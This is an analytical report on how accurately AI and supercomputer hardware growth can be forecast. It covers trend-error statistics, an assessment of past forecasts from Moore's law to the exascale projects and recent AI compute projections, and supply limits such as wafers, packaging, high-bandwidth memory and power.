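| TOP500, sum of all machines, 2010–2026 | 1.5× | 0.07 |
| TOP500, first machine, 2015–2026 | 1.5× | 0.19 |
| New AI computing capacity, 2023–2025 | 3.4× | 0.21 |

The value for the TOP500's fastest machine comes from the yearly scores in *Fastest supercomputer by year* and TOP500's scores for the two latest leaders. The value for the TOP500 sum is less reliable because it is based on growth over four successive four-year periods. The value for AI capacity is based on just three yearly growth factors, of about 6, 2.5 and 2.7, and mostly reflects the surge of 2023.

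The two TOP500 series grew at the same average rate, but the sum is more predictable than the top machine. With these values and the simple formula, the standard error of a four-year forecast is a factor of 1.4 for the sum and 2.8 for the top machine. For a ten-year forecast, the factors are 1.9 and 6.8. In the sum, early deliveries at some centers partly offset delays at others, whereas the top machine's performance depends on whether a single project is finished.

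Fast-improving technologies also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a curve to this relationship. At growth of 2.5× a year, the line gives a K of 0.31 and the curve gives 0.21. Both values are slight extrapolations, since DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved by 2.3× a year. They don't know why the relationship exists, but it suggests that a K of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption for AI hardware and may be optimistic.

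### Forecasting from time or from production

So far these forecasts have used nothing but the passage of time. In this general form, Moore's law means that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−μt)

where B is a constant and μ is the rate of decline. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on x, the number of units ever produced:

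cost = B × x^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such rules on 62 technologies. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tried a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual production, and two combinations. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The rule based on annual production was worse over short horizons, which suggests that experience matters as well as factory size. The combination of time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but with series this short an extra variable mostly helps a model fit noise, and the combination forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

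In the abstract's summary, that errors grow at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year", the 2.5% refers to the square root of the error measured in powers of ten. That root starts at about 0.17 and rises by 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast misses by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. These errors are much smaller than those in the example above because most of the technologies, many of them chemicals, change slowly. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how volatile a technology is than from choosing the best rule.

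The two leading rules give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), putting that in place of x in Wright's law gives

cost = constant × e^(−wgt)

If cost falls as a power w of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost falls exponentially at rate μ = w × g, as in Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated w, g and μ separately for 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). For transistors, w is 0.849 and g is 0.582, so their product is 0.494, close to the measured rate of cost decline of 0.498. For memory chips, the product is 0.431 and the measured rate is 0.446.

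Cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production jumps around, because each year's output is small compared with everything made before. This makes it hard to separate an effect of production from an effect of time using past data. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and its forecasts were still only slightly better than those of Moore's law.

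Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when investment changes how fast production grows. If cumulative transistor production had grown by a factor of 1.34 a year instead of 1.79, Moore's law would still have predicted a 7.3-fold fall in cost over four years, while Wright's law would have predicted a 2.7-fold fall. If making more causes costs to fall, a government can speed up progress by buying more, and a collapse in demand slows it down. But Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost doesn't establish the cause. Cheaper products also attract more buyers, and expected sales may lead companies to spend more on research.

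Under Wright's law, if investment in AI hardware dropped, companies would buy fewer chips and the price of each unit of computing power would fall more slowly. Errors in forecasts of spending and of cost would then tend to reinforce each other instead of canceling out.

### From unit costs to the amount of hardware

These tests mostly check forecasts of the cost of one unit, but power companies and regulators want to know how much hardware people will buy. About 70% of the growth of the leading AI supercomputers, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending, which the hindcasts did not cover.

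Spending may also follow an exponential trend less closely than cost does. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond write that production "seems more likely to deviate systematically from increasing exponentially", though they call this work exploratory. Production data from Lafond and colleagues give a rough idea of the volatility. K for yearly production, in powers of ten, was 0.07 for transistors, 0.11 for memory chips, 0.13 for hard disks and 0.36 for laser diodes. New AI capacity, at 0.21, is within this range.

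Installed capacity should be easier to forecast than new capacity over short horizons. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for how much summing past production smooths yearly fluctuations. When production grows by 2.5× a year, the growth of the total is about 65% as volatile as the growth of production, so a K of 0.2 for new chips becomes about 0.13 for all installed chips. This is an approximation because the derivation assumes small shocks. Over many years the advantage disappears, because most of the total then consists of recent production.

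The largest machine is harder still to forecast, because its record rises in jumps that do not fit the normal distribution in the model. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the growth in the performance of the TOP500's top machine between 2015 and 2026 came in 2016, 2020 and 2022. AI records also come from few projects. According to ITPro, the two largest of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 contained 2.12 million H100-equivalents, 13% of the total computing power at the 96 sites. For a one-year forecast, checking whether such projects are on schedule would be more informative than refining an estimate of K.

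The choice of technologies probably makes the published errors look too small. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies without a statistically significant improvement, including gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. This made sense in a study of improving technologies, but they used each full series to decide, and a forecaster halfway through the series couldn't have known which trends would last. They also removed half of the remaining technologies at random and got similar results. This shows the findings don't depend on a small group of technologies, but it can't correct a bias in what researchers originally chose to record. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because their data come from published studies of learning curves.

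A similar bias affects AI hardware. People began to compile inventories of AI supercomputers because the machines were already growing unusually fast. When people pick the fastest of many trends, part of its speed is usually luck, and growth tends to be slower afterwards. Farmer and Lafond also found that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than eleven years ahead, although they had few series long enough to test this.

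### Trends that break

The random walk has a constant drift, so it doesn't allow for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the drift. Growth in the combined performance of the TOP500 slowed at such a break in 2013, and a forecast at the old rate then overshot by a further factor of 1.3 each year.

With 20 years of data, a K of 0.07 and correlated shocks, the formula gives a standard error of a factor of 2.7 for a forecast 13 years ahead. Extending the old trend to November 2026 gave a forecast 32 times too high, a miss of 3.4 standard deviations. According to the formula, a miss that large should happen less than once in a thousand forecasts. This K is a rough estimate, but it would have to be about 1.7 times as large to bring the miss within two standard deviations.

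The apparent size of a shortfall also depends on the trend line used to measure it. A chart in The Next Platform (2025) puts the TOP500's total performance at about half of what its trend line predicts, compared with a thirtieth of what the trend up to 2013 predicts. The chart's line must therefore be much flatter than the earlier one. Fitting a line to data that include the years after a break makes the break look smaller.

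Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but they kept technologies whose trends had changed, so their measured errors include the effects of those changes. They conclude that breaks are not "so large and so common" as to make forecasting impossible. This conclusion holds for their sample as a whole, so it offers little reassurance to a planner who depends on one technology. Breaks may also partly explain why θ has to be so high in the pooled data, since a changed growth rate looks like a long run of shocks in the same direction.

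A forecaster can limit the error from a change in trend by using only recent years, but this makes the estimated growth rate noisier. With a K of 0.2, the standard error of the growth rate is a factor of 1.21 a year from six years of data and 1.12 from sixteen. In the hindcasts, errors fell as the window grew from 4 years to 16, so older data improved the forecasts for most technologies. For the TOP500 after 2013, older data made them worse. By late 2019, a six-year window would no longer have included any of the old trend, while a forecast from the whole series would still have been too high. Forecasters can't tell in advance whether older data will help, but they can compare forecasts from a short window and a long one to see how much the choice matters.

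### Intervals for one, three and ten years

Pilz and colleagues' 90% interval of 2.4× to 2.7× a year is right if machines scatter independently around a fixed trend line. If shocks are permanent and K is 0.2, six years of data give a wider interval of about 1.8× to 3.4×. Correlated shocks would widen it further.

The next table projects growth of 2.5× a year with the same K, six years of past data and correlated shocks.

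| Horizon | Growth on trend | One standard deviation either way | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5× | 1.5–4.1× | 1.1–5.6× |
| 3 years | 16× | 4.6–53× | 2.1–116× |
| 10 years | 9,500× | 420–215,000× | 57–1.6 million× |

The one-year interval is probably too wide. In the fifteen-month test, each new record for the largest AI site was within 31% of the trend. In November 2026, the larger of the two sites in ITPro's figures must have had at least 1.06 million H100-equivalents, at least 10% more than the trend implied. These observations all come from a single historical series, so they can't rule out a K of 0.2, but a planner who also follows site construction could reasonably allow for a factor of about 1.5 in either direction over one year.

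For a three-year forecast, the simple formula gives a narrower 90% interval, from 3× to 78×, but the top is still 25 times the bottom. The range is less of a problem for decisions that depend on a date, because an error of one standard deviation, a factor of 2.7 to 3.4, means reaching a given size 12 to 16 months early or late.

The calculation no longer gives a usable range at ten years, because it extrapolates ten years from only six years of data and ignores cost. If the cost of the largest machine kept growing by 1.9× a year from Colossus's $7 billion, it would pass $4 trillion within ten years, even in the middle of the forecast. Limits on spending and supply are therefore a better guide to the upper end than past volatility.

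The same formulas give shorter planning horizons than those calculated earlier, which assumed a fixed error in the growth rate. With a K of 0.2, someone who can tolerate a threefold error can plan about two and a half to three and a half years ahead, instead of nearly five. Someone who can tolerate only a factor of 1.5 can plan about eight months ahead, instead of 22. A technology as steady as the transistor, with a K of 0.1 and sixteen years of data, has a standard error of only a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 after three years.

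## How past forecasts and roadmaps turned out

Real forecasters choose which trend to extend and draw on what they know about engineering and budgets, whereas a hindcast applies a fixed rule to past data. They also often work for the organization that wants the machine. Few of their forecasts have known outcomes yet, but only those few show how judgment, targets and hopeful dates affect forecast error.

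### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, had only a handful of data points, the oldest from 1959. They showed the number of components on the most economical chip doubling every year, to about 64. He extended the trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components in 1975. He later counted about nine doublings in that decade instead of ten, which gives roughly 32,000. His forecast was therefore about twice the actual number, or one year early, over a period in which the number of components grew about 500-fold.

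Moore's second forecast was less accurate at first. In 1975 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until about 1980, then double every two years. Most accounts mention only the slower rate. Five more yearly doublings would have put about a million components on a chip in 1980. The largest memory chips sold that year stored 64 kilobits, with a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or some 130,000 components plus control circuits. The forecast was roughly seven times too high because the slowdown had come almost immediately.

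The two-year doubling then lasted for more than four decades. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion, a doubling every 2.0 years. But the H100's die is nearly 70 times as large, so the number of transistors per square millimeter doubled only every 2.7 years. In 1975 Moore had named larger dies as one source of growth, and designers have now almost exhausted it.

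### What the industry roadmaps could and could not bring about

Chipmakers relied on different suppliers for the new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and test equipment that each generation of chips needed. Suppliers had to start work years ahead, and those who were ready two years too early or too late had no customers. So from the early 1990s the American industry association published a roadmap, with tables of the dimensions and speeds that chips should reach each year. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade, and the 2015 edition was the last.

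Some people therefore claim that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling plan, meaning that chips improved on schedule because everyone had invested on the assumption that they would. The roadmaps allow a rough test of this claim. Their editors forecast several quantities that depended on the same suppliers, and some of those forecasts were much more accurate than others.

The editors were too cautious about transistor size and far too optimistic about clock speed. In the 1994 edition, they scheduled chips with 130-nanometer features for 2004, but Intel was selling them in 2001. Companies treated the date as one to beat, since a company that only met it would have fallen behind. In the 2001 edition, the editors expected clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) reports that most processors had peaked at about 3 gigahertz around 2005 because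 of heat. The forecast for 2010 was nearly four times too high, and the one for 2016 was about seven times too high, since fast desktop processors then ran at around 4 gigahertz.

Coordination evidently couldn't overcome the end of Dennard scaling. It didn't set the pace of shrinking either, since companies ran ahead of the schedule and chips had been improving exponentially for three decades before the first roadmap. The roadmaps probably made progress more regular by coordinating suppliers, but may have done little to make it faster. This is a judgment, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without them. It suggests that an industry's published schedule deserves more trust than a trend alone only when suppliers already know roughly how to make the product.

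### The exascale machine that was due in 2015, 2018 or 2020

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked a panel led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame what it would take to build a one-exaflop/s machine by 2015. DARPA wanted the machine to use no more than 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks. The previous thousandfold increase, from teraflop/s to petaflop/s, took about twice as long as DARPA was allowing for this one.

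The panel identified four challenges: power, memory, keeping huge numbers of processors busy, and hardware failures. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) quotes the panel calling power "the most pervasive of the four". At one exaflop/s, each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt, so the 20 MW goal allowed 20 picojoules per operation. Arithmetic circuits then used about 70, and Kogge expected that to fall to 5 or 10 within a decade. But each operation also needs nearly 200 bits moved in and out of memory, and he put the total energy with conventional designs at 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules in 2015, which would have meant 1 to 10 gigawatts.

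The panel therefore designed a machine from scratch. Bill Dally, then at Stanford, sketched a chip with memory chips attached directly to it and 742 small cores, each with four arithmetic units. The design lowered the voltage to 0.5 volts to save energy. The whole machine would have needed 583 racks, more than 160 million cores and 67 MW. Even the 67 MW estimate assumed that programs would rarely fetch data from distant memory. A later study put the likely power use nearer 500 MW.

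The report appeared in September 2008 and shocked the field, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. In his slides *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) expected ordinary engineering to reach exascale "at best 2020ish", and to need more than 20 MW. By 2011 he was writing that a practical exascale machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

The panel was right about 2015. The fastest machine that year, China's Tianhe-2, did 34 petaflop/s on about 18 MW. At the same efficiency, an exaflop/s would have drawn some 525 MW, close to the later study's estimate. The pessimism about the longer term was mistaken. TOP500's *June 2022* (2022) lists Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at 1.102 exaflop/s and 52.23 gigaflop/s per watt, which works out to 21.1 MW, or 19 picojoules per operation. Efficiency had improved about 27-fold in the nine years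 since Tianhe-2's debut, or 1.4× a year.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) buys the country's largest scientific machines. In October 2010 its Exascale Initiative Steering Committee aimed for 200 petaflop/s on 15 MW in 2015 and one exaflop/s on 20 MW in 2018. The second date assumed that another thousandfold step would take ten years, about as long as the last. Summit reached a peak of 200 petaflop/s in 2018, three years late, on roughly 10 MW. The leading machine that year delivered only an eighth of an exaflop/s, and Frontier reached the exaflop/s goal in 2022, four years late. Both machines met or nearly met their power goals. The department had refused to relax its speed or power targets, so the whole error was in the timing.

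Others set later dates as the difficulties became clearer. Watson (2011), in *Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a talk from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, hoped for exascale in about 2020. CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems* reports a new deadline of 2023, and The Next Platform describes a DOE project to deliver at least two exascale systems that year.

Two views from April 2013 differed sharply on how much power an exascale machine would need. Wu-chun Feng, who founded the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, thought a figure closer to 100 MW was more realistic than 20 MW, according to AIwire (2013). JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) that engineers could probably build a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop/s within 20 MW in six to ten years. Frontier arrived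 nine years later. JASON had the advantage of making its forecast later than the program offices, and it gave a range of years where they gave a single year.

The power estimates of 2008 proved too high for the 2020s partly because the panel underrated one kind of parallelism, doing many operations in each clock cycle. *Frontier vs Exascale Report* (2022) compares the panel's design with Frontier. Clock speeds had stayed flat since 2008, and the total clock cycles per second across a whole machine had grown only a little more than 14-fold. Most of the thousandfold gain therefore came from doing more operations in each cycle, perhaps 70 times as many. GPUs do this by giving each instruction to a wide block of arithmetic units. The panel had the right idea but did not take it far enough, since Dally's cores had only four of these units each.

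The forecast may also have helped prevent what it predicted. *Frontier*, a paper on the machine's architecture, credits the DARPA report with informing the department's work, and the department then paid chipmakers to develop more efficient hardware. If the warning led people to solve the problem, the forecast shouldn't count as an ordinary miss.

The pessimists were right about memory. JASON gave 50 petabytes as the target for an exascale machine and doubted that DOE could afford much more, but Frontier has only about 9 petabytes. JASON had warned that an exascale machine with little memory and slow access to it might serve many of DOE's own applications poorly. It advised building smaller, better balanced machines instead of aiming for exascale by 2020. A forecast of "exascale" could therefore be correct as measured by the HPL benchmark even though the machines did not fully provide the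 scientific capability people had associated with the word.

### Aurora and the risk in a single project

Aurora was supposed to be an intermediate step. In April 2015 DOE awarded Intel $200 million to deliver a 180-petaflop/s machine to Argonne National Laboratory in 2018, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora*. The plan depended on a processor called Knights Hill and on Intel's new 10-nanometer manufacturing process, and both ran late.

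*Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* (Feldman, 2017) reported in October 2017 that the Department of Energy (DOE) was moving Aurora's delivery to 2021 and raising its speed above one exaflop/s. Feldman suspected that a manufacturing delay was the cause, but thought Intel might also have diverted engineers to AI chips or run into trouble with the network. A DOE review committee saw "a credible path to success". In March 2019 the DOE announced the new contract, now worth over $500 million (Department of Energy, 2019).

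Intel then fell behind with its next process as well. Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer* notes that Intel had given misleading information about the length of both manufacturing delays, so its customer had little to base a forecast on. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) describes Aurora as still waiting for Intel's graphics chip and main processor when Frontier took first place in May 2022. Aurora passed one exaflop/s on HPL in 2024, six years later than Argonne had originally planned to have the machine, with a score of 1.012. WikiChip gives its peak as 1.98 exaflop/s, eleven times the speed in the original plan, and its price as around $600 million, three times the original.

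In early 2018, it was much safer to forecast when the United States would have an exascale machine than when a particular laboratory would have one. Route Fifty's *Exascale* (2018) gives the Department of Energy's dates as 2021 for Aurora and 2021 to 2022 for both Frontier and El Capitan. Frontier, which used AMD's chips, was on time. Oak Ridge had signed the build contract in May 2019, earlier than planned, according to a progress report by the department (2019). El Capitan entered the ranking in November 2024, two to three years late, and Aurora reached its goal three years late, although all three projects had the same sponsor and much the same technical aim. The same article had China reaching exascale by 2020, but nobody can properly check that forecast because Chinese centers kept their largest machines off the ranking.

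### Forecasts of AI computing

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing used for the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or 11.5× a year. They cautioned that past growth couldn't show how long the trend would last, but many readers assumed it would continue.

The trend was about to fail, or already had. The largest run in OpenAI's data was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, presented in October 2017. It took a little under 2,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at one petaflop/s). OpenAI's GPT-3, which was among the largest training runs known when it appeared in May 2020, took 3,640. On the trend, training compute should have grown about 550-fold in those 31 months, but it had only roughly doubled, so the extrapolation was about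 280 times too high.

The computing used in the largest AI training runs grew quickly at first because it started from a low level. In 2012 researchers trained a leading image-recognition model on two gaming chips. A company that already owned thousands of chips could make such a run many times larger by assigning more of them to it, without buying any. Once the largest runs used a substantial part of a company's hardware, their growth was limited by the company's budget and chips. The trend line was also too steep because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time.

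Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022) that if the old trend continued, one training run would cost as much as the yearly output of the United States by about 2026. If compute grows 11.5× a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of a run grows about eightfold a year. At that rate, a $10 million run would cost $3 trillion six years later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend could not last and that developers would have to rely less on adding computing power.

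The first conclusion was correct, but the second underestimated how far growth could continue at a slower rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2× a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of 4–5× a year over a longer period. This was much slower than the rate Lohn and Musser had shown to be unaffordable, but fast enough for computing power to remain one of the main ways developers improved their models.

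Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy needed a longer forecast for her draft report of 2020 on when AI might transform the economy. She split the problem into price and spending. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every two and a half years, or grow 1.32× annually. She expected developers to be willing to spend $1 billion on a single run in 2025, and that sum to double every two years until it approached 1% of national output. Multiplying her figures for 2025 gives

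10^17 FLOP per dollar × 4 × 10^9 dollars = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The match is close for a five-year forecast, partly because two errors offset each other. At 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost about $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is somewhat less than Cotra allowed, but each dollar bought nearly twice the computation she expected. In August 2022 she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar had bought in 2020. She also moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mostly for reasons unconnected with hardware prices. Her assumption about spending after 2025 implies growth of 1.4× a year, which now looks low because the hardware cost of the leading machines has been growing at 1.9× a year.

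### The AI 2027 forecast after a year and a half

The most detailed public forecast of the world's AI hardware is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Dean multiplied a 1.35× yearly gain in chip efficiency, the historical rate, by a 1.65× yearly increase in the chip area manufactured. He based the second figure on the two steps he thought would limit production, joining chips to their memory and making the memory. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to beat their plans and double output each year, then divided by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. The next table compares his results with Epoch AI's sales estimates.

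| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean's figure | Epoch AI's sales estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Total, end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 6.5 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 14 |
| Total, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Total, end of 2026 | 40 | about 53, if growth stays at 2.6× |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 total was only 10% too low, but again because two errors offset each other. His starting point was about 30% higher than Epoch AI's, perhaps partly because Epoch AI's series begins in 2022 and leaves out older chips. But new capacity rose by 2.7× in 2025, faster than the 2.2× he expected. If efficiency improved by 1.35×, production must have doubled, which is what he would have forecast without the deduction for difficulty. Only the error in the growth rate compounds, so the two errors will stop offsetting each other, and by the end of 2026 the forecast will probably be about a quarter too low.

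Dean also expected the leading AI company's computing power to grow 3.4× a year from 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which implies about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million by then, of which Anthropic probably had over 1 million and OpenAI significantly more. That puts OpenAI between 1 and 3 million, so the forecast was at least roughly right.

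His electricity figure looks less accurate. He predicted that all AI data centers would need 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a demand of over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone in Epoch AI's count. Colossus draws about twice its chips' rated power once servers and cooling are included. If that ratio is typical, total demand would have been above 20 gigawatts with every chip running.

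Forecasting panels and markets add very little so far, because few of their questions about AI hardware can be scored yet. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) opened in September 2025 and had no forecasts the next month. Its answer scale ran from 15 million to 200 million units. If these are H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's count had passed 15 million by January 2026, two years before the question's target date. Epoch AI has extrapolated that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 projection will soon provide a useful test.

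### Which errors were large, and in which direction

Forecasts of chip technology, spending and project delivery went wrong in different ways. When a chip technology reached a limit, as clock speeds did, forecasts that assumed continued progress became less accurate every year. The obstacle that made the clock-speed roadmap too optimistic also led to long-range warnings about exascale power consumption, which proved too pessimistic because engineers can sometimes work around a limit. Late projects finished two to six years behind schedule, which was a large error for the laboratory concerned but a modest one for anyone relying only on the progress of the industry as a whole.

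Spending caused the largest error, which was in the extension of the *AI and Compute* trend. It probably also caused much of the smaller error in Dean's forecast, since suppliers doubled output because customers were willing to pay for it. The two errors were in opposite directions. The 2018 trend included a one-time shift of existing chips to larger runs, so extending it gave estimates that were too high. By 2025 forecasters were wary of such surges, and their estimates were too low, as were the power and cost that Pilz and colleagues' trend implied for the largest site.

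More of the forecasts in the table were too high or too early than too low. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because several concern the same exascale effort and people are more likely to remember spectacular failures. The sizes of the errors are more informative than the count. The AI forecasts that were too low missed by a factor of 1.3 or less, over five years at most, while the extended 2018 trend was hundreds of times too high. If the boom ended, the recent forecasts that were too low would soon be too high.

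| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 65,000 components in 1975 | About 32,000 | 2× too high | Chip technology |
| Moore, 1975 | Yearly doubling to 1980, then every two years | Slower pace began at once, then held | 7× too high in 1980 | Chip technology |
| US roadmap, 1994 | 130-nanometer chips in 2004 | 2001 | 3 years too late | Competition between chipmakers |
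| International roadmap, 2001 | 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 | About 3 | Nearly 4× too high | Heat |
| Kogge's panel, 2008 | No exaflop/s on 20 MW by 2015 | Correct; 21 MW in 2022 | None for 2015 | – |
| Exascale Initiative Steering Committee, 2010 | 1 exaflop/s on 20 MW in 2018 | 2022, on 21 MW | 4 years too early | Chip efficiency |
| JASON, 2013 | 1 exaflop/s peak within 20 MW in 6–10 years | 9 years, on 21 MW | Almost none | – |
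| Aurora, first plan, 2015 | 180 petaflop/s in 2018 | Redesigned; 1.012 exaflop/s in 2024 | 6 years too early | Intel's manufacturing |
| Aurora, second plan, 2017 | Over 1 exaflop/s in 2021 | 2024 | 3 years too early | Intel's manufacturing |
| *AI and Compute* trend, 2018, extended | 550-fold growth by May 2020 | About twofold | 280× too high | Spending limits |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP affordable in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 used | 1.25× too low | Hardware price |
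| Dean, 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents at end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.1× too low | Production and spending |

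## Supply limits and construction schedules

A forecaster can also ignore past growth and count what people are able to build. A chip that goes into service in 2028 will come from a factory that already exists or is under construction, and it will need memory, electricity and a building, which someone has to order well ahead. The scarcest of these sets the limit. Counting supply guards against extending a trend beyond what anyone could make or afford, but suppliers often revise their plans, so today's plans can make the limit look lower than it is.

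### An estimate for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimated the supply of power and chips in 2030, mostly from suppliers' plans, and how much of it one developer could use for a run of two to nine months. They also calculated how large a run the available data and the speed of communication between chips would allow.

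| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate how much power the run would need, they started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including servers and cooling, that took 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but they expected chips to be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long:

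27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) assumes that the power capacity of American data centers will grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses will take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. A company that had a third of that and committed 80% of its share to one training run would have about 8 GW for the run.

The data limit comes from the size of the web, which holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute. Images, video and audio might triple the supply of data. The latency limit exists because training adjusts a model in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Adding chips lets a developer process more data per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data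 improves the model very little.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also considers continued growth feasible, but lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Since 2024, however, power supply has grown much faster than Sevilla and colleagues expected, and chip supply has tightened.

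### Wafers, packaging and memory

Factories print chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, could process about 2.2 million wafers in 2024 on its two most advanced production lines, known as 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer. The 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the 5-nanometer line, so Sevilla and colleagues did not expect wafers to be the main limit.

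Much of that spare capacity is probably gone. If 2 million H100s used 5% of the line, the whole line could have made 40 million a year. Manufacturers sold about 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and they will sell about 33 million in 2026 if the total stock grows 2.6×. At the H100's computing power per wafer, those sales would take 35% of the line in 2025 and more than 80% in 2026. The real shares are lower, because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer and many are made on other lines, but AI chips no longer use only a minor share of the line's capacity.

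TSMC can't increase wafer production quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment. A new factory takes four to five years.

Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, has expanded faster. TSMC's packaging lines could handle about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and analysts projected about 35,000 by the end of 2024. TSMC then planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026, to about 90,000 wafers a month. If chips also became 1.35× as efficient each year, packaging would allow the amount of new computing power to grow 2.2× a year. Sales have grown a little faster than that, at 2.5× a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so either packaging grew faster than planned or newer chips made better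 use of it.

Production of high-bandwidth memory is harder to expand. In 2024 its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and one analyst firm expected production to grow by 45% a year. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, which works out to about 125 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. If new computing power grows 2.5× a year and chips don't get less memory per unit of speed, memory output has to grow at least 2.5× a year too, much faster than the 45% forecast.

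Memory makers partly closed the gap by switching production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. Sevilla and colleagues attribute much of the two- to threefold growth of 2024 to this switch. But a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each switch removes more memory from the general market than it adds to AI chips. Demand for AI has therefore produced a shortage that also affects buyers of phones, laptops and mid-sized supercomputers.

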